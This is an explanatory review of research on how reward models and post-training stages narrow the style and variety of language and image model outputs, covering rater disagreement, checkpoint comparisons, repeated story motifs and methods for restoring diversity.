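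The model trained on edits learned something about professional taste. Nine professional writers who ranked new texts agreed with it 66% of the time. When Shaib and colleagues ran it on the texts their copy-editors had marked for slop, its scores tended to fall as the number of marked problems rose, with a correlation of 0.48 for news articles but only 0.19 for short answers to search queries.

Reward models predict taste poorly even when raters have a clear preference. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs of creative texts without objective faults such as bad grammar. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) explains how the pairs were chosen. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common scoring guide, then rated texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair was included only if at least two of three evaluators preferred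 the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

Ordinary reward models agreed with the evaluators on 52.7% of these pairs, barely better than guessing. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed on 81.8%, so the texts contained enough information to predict the evaluators' taste, and the ordinary models failed to use it. Individual models' agreement rates also varied between genres, from 18% to 92%, so a model with a good average can still perform very poorly on a particular genre, such as poetry.

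Ordinary reward models may instead respond to the styles of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under others, and compared this with the text's reward. The rewards were correlated with the styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in preference data. This is only a correlation, and people may like some of the same features. But if a reward model has learned to favour the style of earlier models, training with it would pass that style on to new ones.

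### When raters disagree

Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per answer, which makes it hard to tell real disagreement from careless rating. Jiang and colleagues chose 15 varied answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts for *Artificial Hivemind* and had 25 people rate each answer from 1 to 5. They also collected 12,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and found that raters often disagreed.

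The researchers compared people's average rating of each answer with three kinds of automatic score. Scores from six leading reward models had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings, and grades from language models had a correlation of 0.31. The third score, how predictable each answer was to language models, had a correlation of 0.36, so the reward models matched people's ratings no better than this measure of familiarity did.

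Jiang and colleagues expected all three to do worse on answers that divided people. The table shows two of the six measures they used to pick the most disputed answers. One is entropy, which is high when ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The other counts the raters who didn't give the most common rating.

| Score | Measure of disagreement | All 750 answers | 120 most disputed | 60 most disputed | 30 most disputed |
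|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Entropy | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Reward models | Outside the majority | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Model judges | Entropy | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Model judges | Outside the majority | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Predictability | Entropy | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Predictability | Outside the majority | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

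The reward models got worse by one of these measures but not by the other, although Jiang and colleagues call the results consistent across methods. A correlation based on 30 answers also has a margin of error of nearly 0.4. The fall for predictability is more convincing because it appears under both measures with 120 answers. Familiar answers may do well mainly where people agree.

Some of the decline may occur because the most disputed answers tend to have similar average ratings, which leaves less variation for any score to predict. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, for example, the average will be near 3.

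This is a bigger problem for the paper's claim that reward models do worse on answers of similar quality. If all the answers were equally good, their ratings would differ only by noise, and even a perfect reward model's scores wouldn't correlate with them. The drop also depends on how the answers are selected. Most methods of selecting the most similar 40% of answers to each prompt gave a correlation of about 0.30, but two methods that selected from all prompts together gave about 0.10. A better test would measure how much a reward model's scores differ between answers that people rate equally. Schaeffer and colleagues, who challenged the paper's evidence for sameness, didn't re-examine these ratings.

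### Requests for blur, gloom and anger

Asking for something most people dislike makes it possible to distinguish obedience to the prompt from general appeal. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur, gloom or disorder. Image generators made a picture from each original caption and each rewritten one. Reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, so the picture that followed it should have scored higher.

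HPSv3, a reward model for pictures, scored the right picture higher only 38% of the time. BLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions without any preference training, did so 96.5% of the time, so the captions weren't too hard to understand. A large AI model labeled which picture was right, but its labels agreed well with people's (kappa 0.80).

HPSv3 isn't built on BLIP, so the gap between them may have causes besides preference training. ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, got 76% right. That is a smaller drop than HPSv3's, but it is better evidence that learning from preferences can make a model worse at checking whether a picture matches the request.

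In a more controlled test, the researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look sad, angry or afraid, trying to leave everything else unchanged. Given a prompt that described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP and 55% for ImageReward. HPSv3 also did worse than chance on fear (32%) and sadness (44%).

The same tendency appeared with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures from a photography dataset in which effects such as blur and grain seemed deliberate. They compared each with a clean generated picture of the same subject, using a prompt that asked for the effect. On average, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

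HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* only 5.23, while polished generated pictures often score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86. The researchers' conference poster, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (2026), reports 1.73 for Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*. These are the most striking results, but they are weaker evidence than the tests with faces and photographs because they compare scores across prompts. Adding five points to every picture's score for one prompt would not change any choice that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable.

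It isn't clear whether HPSv3 learned its raters' taste incorrectly or too well. Its developers accepted only annotators who agreed at least 80% with professional artists, and trained only on pairs where the annotators' agreement gave more than 95% confidence. Guo and colleagues object that this discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. But even raters with ordinary tastes might choose an angry face if the prompt asked for one. If they rarely saw such prompts, the model could have learned to favor cheerful pictures without learning when the prompt calls for something else.

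A generator trained on this kind of score can acquire the same tendency. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev trained partly on an earlier HPS model. When Guo and colleagues asked for angry faces, BLIP scored the match at 0.27 for DanceFlux and 0.51 for Flux Dev. For happy faces, DanceFlux scored higher, at 0.61 against 0.50. Flux Krea, whose makers tuned it to their own taste, scored 0.65 for anger.

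### Whether most people want polish

A polished default may be reasonable, since a product needs some default and most users may want bright, clean pictures and smooth prose. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, as long as it does something else when the user asks. That doesn't justify a reward model that prefers a smile when the prompt asks for anger. Guo and colleagues also note that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image do well with both conventional and unconventional requests.

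Public rankings support the reply less than one might expect. The reward model trained on professional edits agreed with 51.0% of 1,959 LM Arena votes. If the public liked exactly what editors cut, agreement should have been well below 50%. The votes seem almost unrelated to the editors' standards, at least as this model learned them. They were hard for every program to predict, and OpenAI's o3 did best at 59.6%. Voters partly reward length, since *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis in which controlling for length substantially reordered a ranking based on crowdsourced votes.

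The general readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* are better evidence because they judged writing quality directly. They chose the AI excerpt 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. This shows a preference for the default style, but a style chosen in 60% of comparisons can still disappoint many of the people who receive it.

### Value capture

Guo and colleagues also argue that a single score can replace the value it was supposed to measure. They take this idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose *Value Capture* (2024) describes a couple on holiday who wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't add enough steps to their Fitbit counts.

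Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, starts with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter a simplified version of those values, such as a number, in their surroundings, often an institution. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's main example is the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools. Applicants used to ask themselves what kind of legal education they wanted, but once the rankings appeared, many aimed for the highest-ranked school.

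Nguyen thinks institutional measures lose subtlety because they must be stable and easy to use on a large scale. Reward models must likewise score huge numbers of outputs quickly and by one standard, so they are likely to lose qualities that are hard to express as a number.

The rest of the comparison works less well. Guo and colleagues say that training changes the goal from making beautiful pictures to making pictures that score highly, but a generator has no richer idea of beauty for the score to replace. A company might have one, and Nguyen's definition includes groups, but it excludes measures that people keep checking against what they really want. Developers who change the reward model when the pictures look wrong are doing this kind of checking, like someone who stops counting steps when it no longer makes them healthier.

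Capture would begin with what Nguyen calls "application capture", in which developers still said they cared about beauty but based every decision on the score. Tests of reward models can show that the score is a poor guide, but finding out whether developers follow it anyway would require studying how they work.

Guo and colleagues suggest that users may be captured too, as they get used to polished pictures and start to want them. They call this "reversed alignment" but don't test it on users. Calling users captured also stretches Nguyen's definition, since they normally don't see the reward score.

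### Wanting a varied set

Even perfectly considered choices, read by a perfect reward model, could lead to a dull set of outputs. Suppose that a reader values a river metaphor at 5 and a thief metaphor at 4.8, but dislikes repetition. Let the value of a set be the average value of its metaphors minus *S*, the average similarity between pairs, with a similarity of 1 for the same metaphor and 0 for different ones. Ten rivers are then worth

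$$5-1=4$$

Five rivers and five thieves have an average value of 4.9. Of the 90 ordered pairs, 40 contain the same metaphor twice, so the set is worth

$$4.9-\frac{40}{90}\approx 4.46$$

The reader prefers the mixed set but would choose the river in every comparison between one river and one thief. Training on those choices would push the generator toward producing ten rivers. To record the reader's preference for variety, researchers would have to ask them to compare whole sets.

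People also can't choose an option they aren't offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can choose only between an apple and a banana. Their choice shows which of the two they prefer, but not that they want a mamey.

The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests, written to reflect different values such as religious tradition or secular reason. They compared these choices with the answers that 21 language models gave to the same requests. The models' answers in English fell within a narrow range that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers separately, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time.

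This experiment was about values, but preference data about prose style would have the same problem if every candidate sounded alike. The models were able to write the missing answers. When the researchers asked for four responses "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%.

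## Comparisons of the same model before and after each training stage

A reward model's preferences affect readers only if training passes them on to the generator. The most direct way to check is to compare the same model before and after each training stage. Some developers make this possible by publishing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage. Consecutive checkpoints differ by only one stage, so that stage must have caused any difference between their outputs. This is nearly an experiment, but each stage combines a training method with particular data, and the comparison alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

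### Summaries before and after reinforcement learning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA, a small base model from Meta, on example summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further by reinforcement learning against a reward model built from about 64,000 human choices between summaries. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted or implied one another about as often as before.

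Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but by much less. This smaller effect is the one most readers would meet.

A reward model can also improve output without reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-4 rated these summaries above those from reinforcement learning, and summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as they were without this selection. Improving the summaries therefore didn't require making them more alike. However, picking the best of 16 is mild selection, and stronger selection might also have reduced variety.

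The researchers also tried raising the KL penalty. Summaries of the same post became even less varied, which is the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful change in variety for a chatbot that follows general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) also warns against relying on one measure. It found that fine-tuning on examples and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs.

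### Random numbers, games and poems

Both versions that wrote summaries had already been fine-tuned, so comparing them couldn't show what that first step removes. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 model with four tuned versions, three of them from successive stages of an open training recipe called Tulu 3.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions gave 7 far more often than chance, and Meta's own tuned version gave it most of the time. The base model's answers were much more evenly spread, but 7 was already its most common answer.

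The researchers also asked for lists of ten such numbers. A truly random list most often contains three repeats, and so did the base model's lists. Every tuned version most often produced a list with no repeats at all. The chance of that happening at random is

$$\frac{11!}{11^{10}}\approx 0.0015$$

or about one in 650. As with faked coin tosses that never contain a long run, there is no wrong number to point to, but the list is too even.

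In two games, the models played against a program that knew their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven places and the program searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the larger models:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly unpredictable | 0 | 71.4 |
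| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After preference tuning | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |

Fine-tuning and preference tuning each made the model much easier to beat at hide and seek, while the final stage made little difference.

West and Potts also tested poems, since predictable hiding places don't show that a model's writing is dull. They held a contest on each of four subjects, including coffee and sleep, with five short poems from the base model and five from each of two tuned versions. People compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests, but it never wrote the most pleasant one and wrote the best-liked one only once. Its winning coffee poem ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!"

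If the three models had been equally original, the base model would have had about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four contests. But people can also find a clumsy line original. Across the contests, originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a modest one (0.34). Training on such preferences would reward poems for being pleasant but not for being original.

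### Stories that lose their contrasts

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked for the effect of each training stage within stories. They cut off stories by human authors partway through and had four checkpoints of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write the rest. The last training stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Of the human stories, 3,023 came from the *New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

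To measure a story's rhythm, the researchers took the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average. The result is high when a story dwells on one subject and then leaps to another. A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence, and an embedding model trained to ignore content measured style. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories; the page-long gaps in emotion are for stages whose percentages the paper shows only as a graph:

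| Measure | Human | Base | Fine-tuned on examples | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | – | – | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | – | – | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | – | – | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

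The final model moved from topic to topic in steps that were 22% more even than the human authors'. The base model, before any post-training, already showed more than a third of that gap.

The emotional changes fit the complaint that generated prose is bland. In Li and colleagues' figures, conflict was 27 percentage points more common in the base model's continuations than in human writing, and 12.5 points less common in the final model's. The gap for surprise and curiosity shrank from 12 points to 8, and the gap for neutral sentences stayed at 16 but changed direction. These figures don't support the paper's statement that the final model was farther from human writing than the base model on each emotional measure.

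The researchers use this claim to answer the objection that post-training only does what a good editor does to overwrought prose, but their checks on other models strengthen that objection. In the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, tuning mostly corrected an excess of conflict, surprise and curiosity. Together, these accounted for 41% of human sentences in the *New Yorker* stories, compared with 55% to 68% of sentences from the base models and 33% to 39% from the tuned versions.

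There is stronger evidence that the final model wrote in much the same way whatever it was continuing. Human authors' use of those emotions differed by 17.8 percentage points between the *New Yorker* and the self-publishing website. The final model's continuations of stories from all three sources were within 3.3 points of one another, and the differences in style nearly disappeared. Readers can learn a house style only if it appears in many kinds of text, as this one did. But nobody rated the continuations, so we don't know whether people noticed any of these changes.

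### Which stage removes the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a smaller model, Olmo 3, through two versions of post-training. One version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the other answers directly. Each checkpoint gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to stories. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each stage, along with two measures of style from Li and colleagues:

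| What varies | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of answers, reasoning version | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Meaning of answers, direct version | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Style of continuations of one opening | 83% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Style across different stories | 14% | 8% | 9% |

Fine-tuning on examples caused most of the decline on three of these measures, and preference tuning caused most of it on the fourth. The style figures need some caution because Li and colleagues gave the base model only the opening of a story but gave the tuned models an instruction as well. This difference may account for some of the first drop.

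The fine-tuning data seem to explain much of the difference between the two versions of Olmo 3. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models. The direct version started from that fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute both the loss and the partial recovery to the number of sources. That is plausible, but the second set of examples also left out the written reasoning and added new tasks.

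Olmo 3's preference tuning made little direct use of human preferences. Its data mostly paired an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, and GPT models judged some of the other pairs. Raters' typicality bias could therefore have reached Olmo 3 only indirectly, through models already shaped by human choices. The summaries that Kirk and colleagues studied are better evidence of how human choices affect a model's output.

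The researchers also tested versions trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and nearly all of it in stories. But GPT-4.1 mini rated their stories no better than the base model's, probably because nothing in their training rewarded good stories. We therefore can't tell from these results whether reinforcement learning that improved the stories would have kept them varied.

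Losing some variety is also an improvement, because wrong answers can differ in many ways and a more accurate model gives fewer of them. The base model solved 56% of the problems in a school mathematics test, and the reasoning version solved 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of two programming tests.

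Stories have no correct answers to separate out in this way. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt amounted to 6.9 distinct ones, on a measure that counts similar stories as partly the same, compared with about 2.6 after full post-training. The judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time, so a reader given a single story may well have been better off with one of theirs. The tuned models' stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's, but they used more varied words and phrases.

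### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one case of sameness to the training data. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo 3 model to write a story, with no other guidance. They sent each model five wordings of the request, 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories in total.

At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The other eight words are the names Mara and Elara and six occupations, including clockmaker and librarian. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

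The models shared the lighthouse but mostly had their own names for the characters. The table gives uses per million words, with a collection of 2,700 recent novels for comparison:

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

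These words are about as rare in web text as in novels. Only OLMo's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno searched the 78,958 stories in its post-training data and found that 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples for fine-tuning, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

The rising percentages don't establish that preference tuning taught the model to write about lighthouses, because the researchers counted only the answer in each preference pair that the developers had marked as better. Preference tuning doesn't push the model toward or away from a word that is equally common in the better and worse answers, so we would also need to know how often lighthouses appeared in the rejected stories.

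The name Elara hardly occurs in the novels but appears 108 times per million words in the stories in the post-training data. Many of those stories come from logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so OLMo may have picked up the name from an earlier model.

### Whether rare words rule out typicality

The typicality account predicts that training will concentrate a model's output on what the base model already produced most often. Some words that trained models use often seem to contradict this, because they are rare in novels, on the web and even in the stories used for post-training.

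But the prediction is about how the base model replies to a particular request, not how common a word is overall. "Kuala Lumpur" is a rare phrase in English, yet it is by far the most likely answer to a question about the capital of Malaysia. Few novelists or people posting online were responding to a bare request to "write a story". Most of the stories in OLMo's post-training data don't resemble such a response either, since they include a great deal of fan fiction about particular characters. A base model could therefore have seen few lighthouses in its training data and still produce them more than any other setting when the request gives no details.

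The favourite needn't be common even then. Suppose that a base model names 2% of its heroes Elias and gives 98 other names to 1% each. An earlier example of typicality bias raised the base probabilities to the sixth power. Doing the same here gives Elias a share of

$$\frac{2^6}{2^6+98\times1^6}=\frac{64}{162}\approx 40\%$$

Small differences between base models could then decide whether the hero is Elias or Mara, which would fit the different names at different companies.

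The rare words therefore neither refute nor support the typicality account. In West and Potts's test with random numbers, the tuned models' favourite was already the base model's favourite. Nobody seems to have made the same check for lighthouses, although OLMo's checkpoints are public. Researchers could ask the base model for a few thousand stories, repeat the request at each later stage, and see when lighthouses become dominant. If the base model seldom produced one, the later preference would have to come from the post-training data or the reward.

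Hamilton and Mimno suggest another cause. Many stories in the post-training data contain copyrighted characters or adult material, and training may steer the model away from these and toward the most harmless stories left. Lighthouse keepers would then appear often because they are inoffensive. They leave this explanation for later work.

### Goblins

A reward can also spread a word that was never typical. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

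OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than for answers to the same problem that didn't. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's outputs then went into the fine-tuning data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

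OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the reward to see whether goblins still appeared, so the evidence consists of these correlations. They are consistent with one another, though, and only OpenAI could have compared the rewards. The reward favoured playful language, which is nearly the opposite of favouring the familiar, but it still produced a repetitive habit. Developers who reward originality could have the same problem if the reward favours a particular way of being original.

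### Whether other options survive

Someone who is tired of stories about lighthouses can ask for one set in a car park, but this works only if the model can still write that story well. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether one-sided training damages this kind of ability in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), though they studied cultural values instead of prose.

Researchers fine-tuned models on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. Each model learned to choose the same side every time. The researchers trained models toward each side of six such contrasts. They also tried preference tuning and reinforcement learning on some of the models.

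The models soon chose the side they were trained toward on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life that the training had left out. This happened even when a model had leaned the other way at first, so training can create a strong default without an existing leaning toward it.

With more training, the models also got worse at taking the other side when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the instruction. They kept the ability to take the other side longer when they could answer in their own words, and some could still argue for a position they no longer picked from a list. A little training in recognising the two sides restored much of the lost ability.

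The experiment by Dierking and colleagues gives a reason to test what models can do on request as well as what they do by default, because a strong default may be harmless at first and become harder to override as training continues. However, real post-training is far less narrow, and a preference for lighthouses isn't a moral value.

### Models that vary too much

It would be wrong to assume that tuned models always vary too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, compares models with the people they are supposed to imitate. If answer *a* has probability *p*(*a*), the chance that two independent answers match is

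$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$$

A model's *C* divided by the human *C* is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if it varies too much.

The researchers started with four small post-trained models and asked them to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the models, the typical ratio was between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, while the fourth was closest to 1. For computer programs, typical ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models. The two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, and the two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike.

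Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from mistakes, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid code.

Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they had started above or below it. On the surveys, every model was within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved the ratios further from 1. The ratio of the model that had started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it fell back toward 1.

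Too little data can cause this. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that *C* is 0.5. A model trained on a small sample might learn a split of 70 to 30, and another trained on a different sample might learn 30 to 70. The errors cancel out on average, but each model has a *C* of 0.58 and repeats itself too much. The opposite error occurs if a model starts out too even. If 90% of people give one answer, the human *C* is 0.82, and a model that still splits its answers equally has a *C* of 0.5, a ratio of only 0.61.

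These results don't conflict with the losses in Olmo 3, because the fine-tuning data here came from thousands of people, while Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from two models.

A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a model answers as people do. If 90% of people say yes to a question and 90% of a model's answers are no, the two have the same *C*.

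## Attempts to restore variety and style

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's output becomes less varied. Attempts to restore variety can help show why, because if developers change one thing and the variety returns, that thing probably mattered. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a change can work without addressing the original cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache without removing what caused it.

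### Asking for five jokes

The simplest fix changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the formula for typicality bias, illustrate it with a request for a joke about coffee. Five separate requests all produced the same joke: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" They then added one sentence to the request, "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The model wrote five different jokes in one reply, each with a probability. "What do you call sad coffee? Depresso" got 0.10, and a joke about cold brew taking a gap year got 0.07.

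Verbalized sampling asks a model for several replies with their probabilities, such as five jokes instead of one. Its developers argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives a particular joke, but when asked for five with probabilities, it gives a varied list, because such lists rarely repeat one joke five times. They also argue that asking for probabilities leads the model to approximate the range of jokes it learned in pretraining. However, the model generates these numbers as it does any other text, and doesn't look them up.

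The researchers tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs per prompt. The automatic score below is 100 × (1 − average similarity). People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | Automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
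| Jokes | Automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems | People | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | People | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | People | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for five responses with their probabilities, made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse on the automatic measure. Asking for five responses without probabilities accounted for 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. In human ratings, the probabilities accounted for more of the gain, especially for stories, where asking for five responses without them made almost no difference.

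The paper also reports that human evaluation scores improved by 25.7%. This figure seems to be for poems, and it measures how different the poems were, not their quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, and the scores it gave fell somewhat with the basic method, though less for larger models.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. It asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions and measured how many of the possible answers they covered. When the instruction was in the user's message, GPT-4o covered 93% with a plain list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, made a larger difference than asking for probabilities, lowering the figures to 76% and 78%.

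The automatic score can also exaggerate how much variety a list recovers. Zhang and colleagues' 30 outputs came from six lists of five. If a model wrote the same five jokes in every list, two outputs chosen at random would be the same joke only 5/29, or 17%, of the time. A model with only five jokes would therefore score far better than one that always told the mugging joke.

Still, the prompting method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity by Zhang and colleagues' measure, and it helped after every stage of post-training they tested. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so post-training must have made that variety less likely to appear rather than erased it. This doesn't show that typicality bias caused the change, because a model that had learned from too few sources could respond to the prompt in the same way.

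Prompting may not be able to recover all of the variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes write stories, then used a language model to label eight features of each story, such as its location and genre. Asking for many different stories in one conversation increased variety, but the tuned models' stories were still less varied than the base models'. The gap also grew with model size, because larger base models were more varied while larger tuned models were mostly less so. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gain more from verbalized sampling, which makes sense if they have more suppressed variety to recover.

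### Changing the reward

Other researchers change the training objective so that users don't need a special prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed how small differences in reward become large differences in probability, start from the same formula. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum when

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}$$

Their method raises the rewards of good but rare answers until this holds, and leaves the rewards of bad answers unchanged. It uses a good answer that the starting model gives often as an anchor for the others. If the starting model compares time to a river 30 times as often as to a thief, and β is 0.1, the thief comparison needs a reward bonus of 0.1 × ln 30, or about 0.34.

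GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The bonus changes only the reward, so the result supports their claim that the usual objective causes some of the sameness. However, the method makes individual answers equally likely, not ideas. If there are 50 good ways to compare time to a river and ten to compare it to a thief, the river comparison will still appear five times as often.

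*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) instead aims to make an answer's probability proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 5 and 4.8 would then get shares of 51% and 49%. At the usual optimum, with equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.02, the odds would favor the first answer by about 22,000 to 1. But proportions only make sense if rewards have a fixed zero, and Bradley–Terry scores don't. Adding 100 to every score would make the two shares almost exactly equal.

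### Changing the pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for direct preference optimisation but changes the pairs of answers the model learns from. In its method, DivPO, the model writes many answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. DivPO then pairs the rarest of the high-scoring answers with the most common of the low-scoring ones, and trains the model to prefer the first.

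In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers then used ordinary preference tuning to teach it to prefer correctly formatted replies over badly formatted ones, and the people it invented became even less varied. No human judged the names, so raters' taste for the familiar can't have caused this further loss of variety.

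DivPO mainly used pairs in which both replies had the right format and the preferred one was rarer. The people described by the resulting model were up to 45.6% more varied than those from ordinary preference tuning. Whether preference tuning narrows a model's output therefore depends a good deal on which pairs developers choose.

Lanchantin and colleagues also report a 74.6% increase in story diversity. However, one of their story tests only asked the model to list five keywords that might appear in a story with a given title, which makes variety easy to count but leaves out plot and style.

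*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model on whole pieces of creative writing. The training objective was changed so that the model learned more from good pieces that differed most from others written for the same prompt. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the texts became 23% more diverse and their quality scores fell by 5%.

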